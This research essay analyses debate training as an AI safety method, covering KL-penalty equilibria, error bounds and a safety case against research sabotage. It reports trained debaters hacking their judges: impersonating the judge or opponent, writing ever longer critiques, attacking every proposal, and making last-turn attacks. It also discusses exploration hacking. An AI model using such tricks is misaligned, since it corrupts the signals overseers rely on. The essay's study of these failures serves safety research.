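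An experiment at the research group Arcadia Alignment gives an idea of how common decisive critiques can be. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 critiques of each proposed solution to a set of programming, puzzle and proof problems. One solution was a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk on a tree. The judge still gave it a 59% chance of being correct after a weak critique, but 0% after a strong one that offered a counterexample. If one critique in 50 is this good, the probability mass on such critiques is 0.02, and its negative log is only 3.9 nats.

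However, the strong critique contains an arithmetic error. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6 and the critique gives 4 as the correct answer, but the true average is 5. The judge was right to reject the formula, although the critique that persuaded it was flawed. A set of texts with the same effect on the judge can therefore include both sound and unsound arguments.

For another wrong program, even the strongest critique in the pool had no working counterexample. Fifty failures imply, with 95% confidence, that critiques with a working counterexample have a probability of less than about 6% under the reference policy. That probability could still be 1% or one in a trillion, and the bound depends on which it is.

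### Why hidden reasoning inflates the count

Many debaters write private reasoning before they speak. Kenton and colleagues limit the length of only the visible critique, so the reasoning can be much longer. If every transcript counts as an action, 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 23,000 nats to the log bound, or 2,000 nats if each token adds 1 nat.

The judge and the opponent never read the reasoning, so all transcripts that end in the same critique have the same payoff. Pooling them leaves the total probability that the reference writes critique c after any reasoning z:

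ρ(c) = Σ ρ(z) · ρ(c | z), summed over z

Sampling accounts for this sum automatically. If one in 10,000 complete samples, reasoning included, ends in a near-best critique, the figure is 9.2 nats regardless of the reasoning's length.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol in which the critic writes private reasoning, a critique and a final response, each up to 768 tokens long. At 1 nat per token, a full-length transcript has a surprise of about 2,300 nats, a third of it from reasoning that the judge never sees.

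Reasoning can even tighten the bound, because a critic that reasons first may find the real flaw more often. Gould and colleagues turned reasoning off to save money. Their critics often raised several false flaws before a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

This pooling assumes that the KL penalty covers the whole transcript. If it covers only the visible text, conditioned on the reasoning before it, a debater can avoid most of the penalty by reasoning its way to a point where the winning text is likely under the reference. The regularized equilibrium would then be closer to a Nash equilibrium than τ suggests, but the penalty would do little to keep the debater near its reference.

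### What a safety argument needs from the equilibrium

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) sets out what debate training would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

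The argument includes two separate claims about the game: that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better with any other policy, and that the agent makes few mistakes in every such equilibrium. It also includes the claims that the error rate stays low during deployment and that the agent cannot do unacceptable harm at that rate.

Bounds on the duality gap are relevant only to the claim about equilibrium, and only if training finds the regularized equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues propose diminishing returns from further training as part of the evidence for convergence. With a KL penalty, returns also diminish at a regularized equilibrium that is highly exploitable, so this evidence would not reveal the error that the penalty introduces.

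To get from a small gap to a low error rate, we also need to know what a wrong answer costs. Suppose an honest debater can secure a payoff h against any opponent, and a debater who gives wrong answers at rate r can be held to h − r·c, where c is the cost per wrong answer. The duality gap is then at least r·c, so

error rate ≤ duality gap / cost of a wrong answer

A gap of 0.01 limits the error rate to 2% if a wrong answer lowers the debater's payoff by 0.5, but it allows a wrong answer every time if the payoff falls by only 0.01. The size of this reduction depends on the judge and the rules of the debate, and lowering τ does not change it.

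Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take, conservatively assuming that every error is as harmful as possible. At a 2% error rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions between resets would take about 20 bad ones. That error rate is based on a gap of 0.01. If each player has 9.2 nats, guaranteeing that gap requires a τ of about 0.0005.

They consider the whole argument weak with current techniques. Its gaps include systematic errors by human judges, which debaters would still exploit at an exact equilibrium, and the lack of any reliable way to tell whether a model has explored all its good strategies.

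### The gap that prover-estimator debate tolerates

The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduced this protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. For example, suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but he can't find a factor, so he doesn't know which range to challenge.

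In the new protocol, Bob only has to give a probability for each of Alice's subclaims. If there are q ranges and he has no idea which one contains the factor, he can give each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She gains only if she can identify an error in his probabilities. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining question.

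Suppose the question is n bits long and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The theorem about equilibria then guarantees that Alice answers wrongly less than 4ε of the time if each player's choice falls short of the best available by less than ε/(2n). The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion much.

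A question of 125 characters has about 1,000 bits. Keeping Alice's error rate below 10% requires an ε of 0.025, and therefore an α below 0.0000125. The limit on α is this small because an honest Alice earns only about 1/n. The stakes rise each round so that catching Bob in a late round can make up for everything Alice lost earlier, which leaves very little of the reward for the initial answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still count 1/n as a large reward, because simple recursive debate can offer as little as 1/nᶜ, where nᶜ is the time needed to check the whole argument.

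The same proof works with a duality gap g in place of the two tolerances:

error rate < 2.5ε + g·n

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.025, a gap of 0.00005 limits the error rate to about 11%. A gap of 0.001 does not limit it, although that gap is only 0.05% of the payoff range. If the near-best-response mass corresponds to 9.2 nats for each player, a gap of 0.00005 requires a τ of about 0.000003. At 200 nats each, the same gap requires a τ of about 0.0000001.

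These temperatures are a rough guide, because the theorem is about Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. The proof constructs Bob's reply from Alice's strategy, which it treats as a fixed function. In a regularized equilibrium, the players randomize over texts, and the theorem does not directly cover random strategies.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This check works only if Bob plays close to a best reply. If a KL penalty keeps Bob near his reference policy, a dishonest Alice can earn as much as an honest one would.

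### Training one debater against a frozen opponent

One test that Buhl and colleagues propose is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward. A KL penalty can also lead to a large fall without any such intent, because a strategy that the reference almost never tries may never come up in training.

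Like any trained attacker, Bob needs a much weaker penalty than before, or none, because he would find nothing new with his old temperature and reference. Any fall in Alice's reward then gives a lower bound on one part of the duality gap, and training Alice against a frozen Bob gives a lower bound on the other part. A small fall would be better evidence that Alice is hard to exploit if Bob were trained several times, each from a different model, and had more room to reason.

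Buhl and colleagues also suggest drawing many samples from a trusted model and measuring how much the best one gains. If that model is the reference and τ = 0.01, the best of 1,000 samples gains at most 0.06 on average at an exact regularized equilibrium. A larger average gain would show that training had not reached that equilibrium.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training language models to debate can make a judge more accurate. Debaters argued for assigned sides, so they had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In later experiments, one model proposed its own answer and another criticized it.

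Kenton and colleagues trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to debate competition mathematics problems, playing both Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each debate eight times. Alice's score was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when Alice trained against the judge alone and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers.

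The difference between the peaks is small, and it rests on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The runs differed more after the peak. With a critic, Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak. Without one, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete.

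This result depended on the word limit. In early experiments without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favored length. Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper. Kenton and colleagues think training debaters will probably lead to this kind of judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

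The formula for the error rate helps explain the collapse. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, a wrong answer barely lowers her payoff, so even a tiny duality gap allows any error rate. A better approximation to the Nash equilibrium of such a game would not make Alice more honest. The word limit changes the game itself by removing the texts that let Bob win even when Alice is right.

A KL penalty might similarly restrain Bob by discouraging very unusual critiques. But Kenton and colleagues mention no KL penalty and describe their training algorithm only as proprietary. Their results cannot test the bounds without a value of τ.

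They did compare checkpoints from different stages of training. After about 40% of the training steps, neither Alice nor Bob consistently gained against slightly earlier or later versions of the other, and there was no clear cycling. This suggests that training had settled, but it does not show that Alice was hard to exploit, because the only opponents tested against Alice were nearby checkpoints of Bob from the same run.

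In a separate experiment, they froze Alice and trained Bob with access to the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. This experiment differs from the test that Buhl and colleagues propose because it rewarded Bob for true verdicts, not for beating Alice. Still, it suggests that for some flawed solutions, a true critique that convinces this judge is hard to find.

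Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if Bob lies, because only Alice's first answer is used after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who has to argue one side as strongly as possible. They note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win, and a strong penalty on Bob makes that harder for him. A developer could give Bob a lower temperature than Alice, but he might use the extra freedom to trick this judge.

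Wells and colleagues saw similar tricks with open models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model debated mathematics problems before a weaker Llama judge. In a single run of each method, proposals became more accurate over training, and debate did better than training against the judge alone. But the judge also rejected correct proposals increasingly often. The critic learned to attack every proposal in harsh language. In the longer protocol, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the proposal in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

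Gould and colleagues chose the best of 10 critiques from each pool instead of training critics. Adding a critic often helped, but across all their problems, choosing better critiques did not measurably change the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Choosing better ones did help on five of the ten programming problems in their main test, where the better critiques found numerical counterexamples.

The best of 10 samples is at most 1.4 nats from the reference, so this experiment provides little evidence about critics who move 50 or 200 nats away. It does show that some exploits are common. When Gould and colleagues chose proposals by the judge's score alone, the highest-scoring of 20 programming solutions won more often but was less likely to be correct, even though this selection moved at most about 2 nats from the reference.

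| Experiment | How the debaters improve | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, proprietary algorithm | None mentioned |
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, standard policy gradient | None mentioned |
| Gould and colleagues | Best of up to 20 samples | None, but at most about 2 nats from the reference |
| Guan and Hou | Reinforcement learning for the prover only | Towards the base model |

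The last experiment in the table is a failed test of prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The prover's reward stayed negative or close to zero, and the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

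The prover's KL divergence from the base model hardly changed during training. A very strong penalty could cause this, but the rewards were noisy, so it is more likely that the prover could not learn from them. In the 1-billion-parameter run, the prover also had at most 20 updates. The estimator was trained to match the answers of a stronger model, not to minimize the prover's reward, so the two were not playing a zero-sum game. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the theory. The results also do not show how exploitable a regularized equilibrium would be, because the prover barely changed from the base model.

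### How far the structure of language helps

The bound of 2,300 nats is arguably irrelevant to real debates, because it assumes that a meaningless string is as likely to be the best critique as a clear explanation of a mistake. Real arguments can be worded in many ways, and a good reference model already gives most of the useful wordings a non-negligible probability. The critiques with counterexamples support this view, since a pool of 50 sometimes contained one that the judge found decisive.

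The reply is that the exploits to worry about are the rare ones, because a regularized equilibrium already uses the common ones. If a text would raise a player's payoff by 0.5, the player mostly ignores it when its surprise is above 0.5/τ:

| τ | Surprise above which the text goes mostly unused | Probability under the reference | Equivalent number of random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 nats | 1 in 150 | less than 1 |
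| 0.05 | 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 | about 1 |
| 0.01 | 50 nats | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | 4 to 5 |
| 0.001 | 500 nats | 1 in 10²¹⁷ | 43 |

At τ = 0.01, a model could therefore finish training without using a string of five random tokens that always fooled the judge. No realistic number of samples from the reference would reveal the string. Wells and colleagues make a related point about best-of-N sampling, which finds only behavior that the original model already shows fairly often. Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer texts through many small changes if the intermediate steps also earn some reward.

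The impersonation that Kenton and colleagues observed shows that such training can make a model use a trick regularly. Suppose that the original model impersonated the judge once in a million solutions and that doing so raised its payoff by 0.2. A KL penalty would have prevented regular impersonation only at a temperature τ above about 0.014. At τ = 0.008, the trained model would still have impersonated the judge regularly.

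The duality gap counts an unused rare text in the same way whether it is a true explanation of Alice's mistake or a trick that works on the judge. Bob's failure to find the explanation lets a wrong answer through, but training is better off without the trick.

The objection is right that 2,300 nats is a poor estimate of the error in a real debate. But 9.2 nats can replace it only if the sampled critiques are close to the best possible one, which sampling usually cannot establish. The exception is when a sampled critique already wins nearly every time. For example, if a critique wins 95% of the time, no other text can do more than 0.05 better, because payoffs cannot exceed 1. If one sample in 50 is that good, the critic can gain at most 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 at τ = 0.01, even if sampling has missed better critiques.

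This check can work when Alice's solution is wrong and a convincing critique is easy to find. When her solution is right, an honest critic should lose, so the sampled critiques should earn close to 0 and the limit of 1 rules out almost nothing. A rare text that persuades the judge to reject a correct answer could then earn the critic almost the full payoff. In experiments by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to attack every proposal, and judges did reject correct answers.
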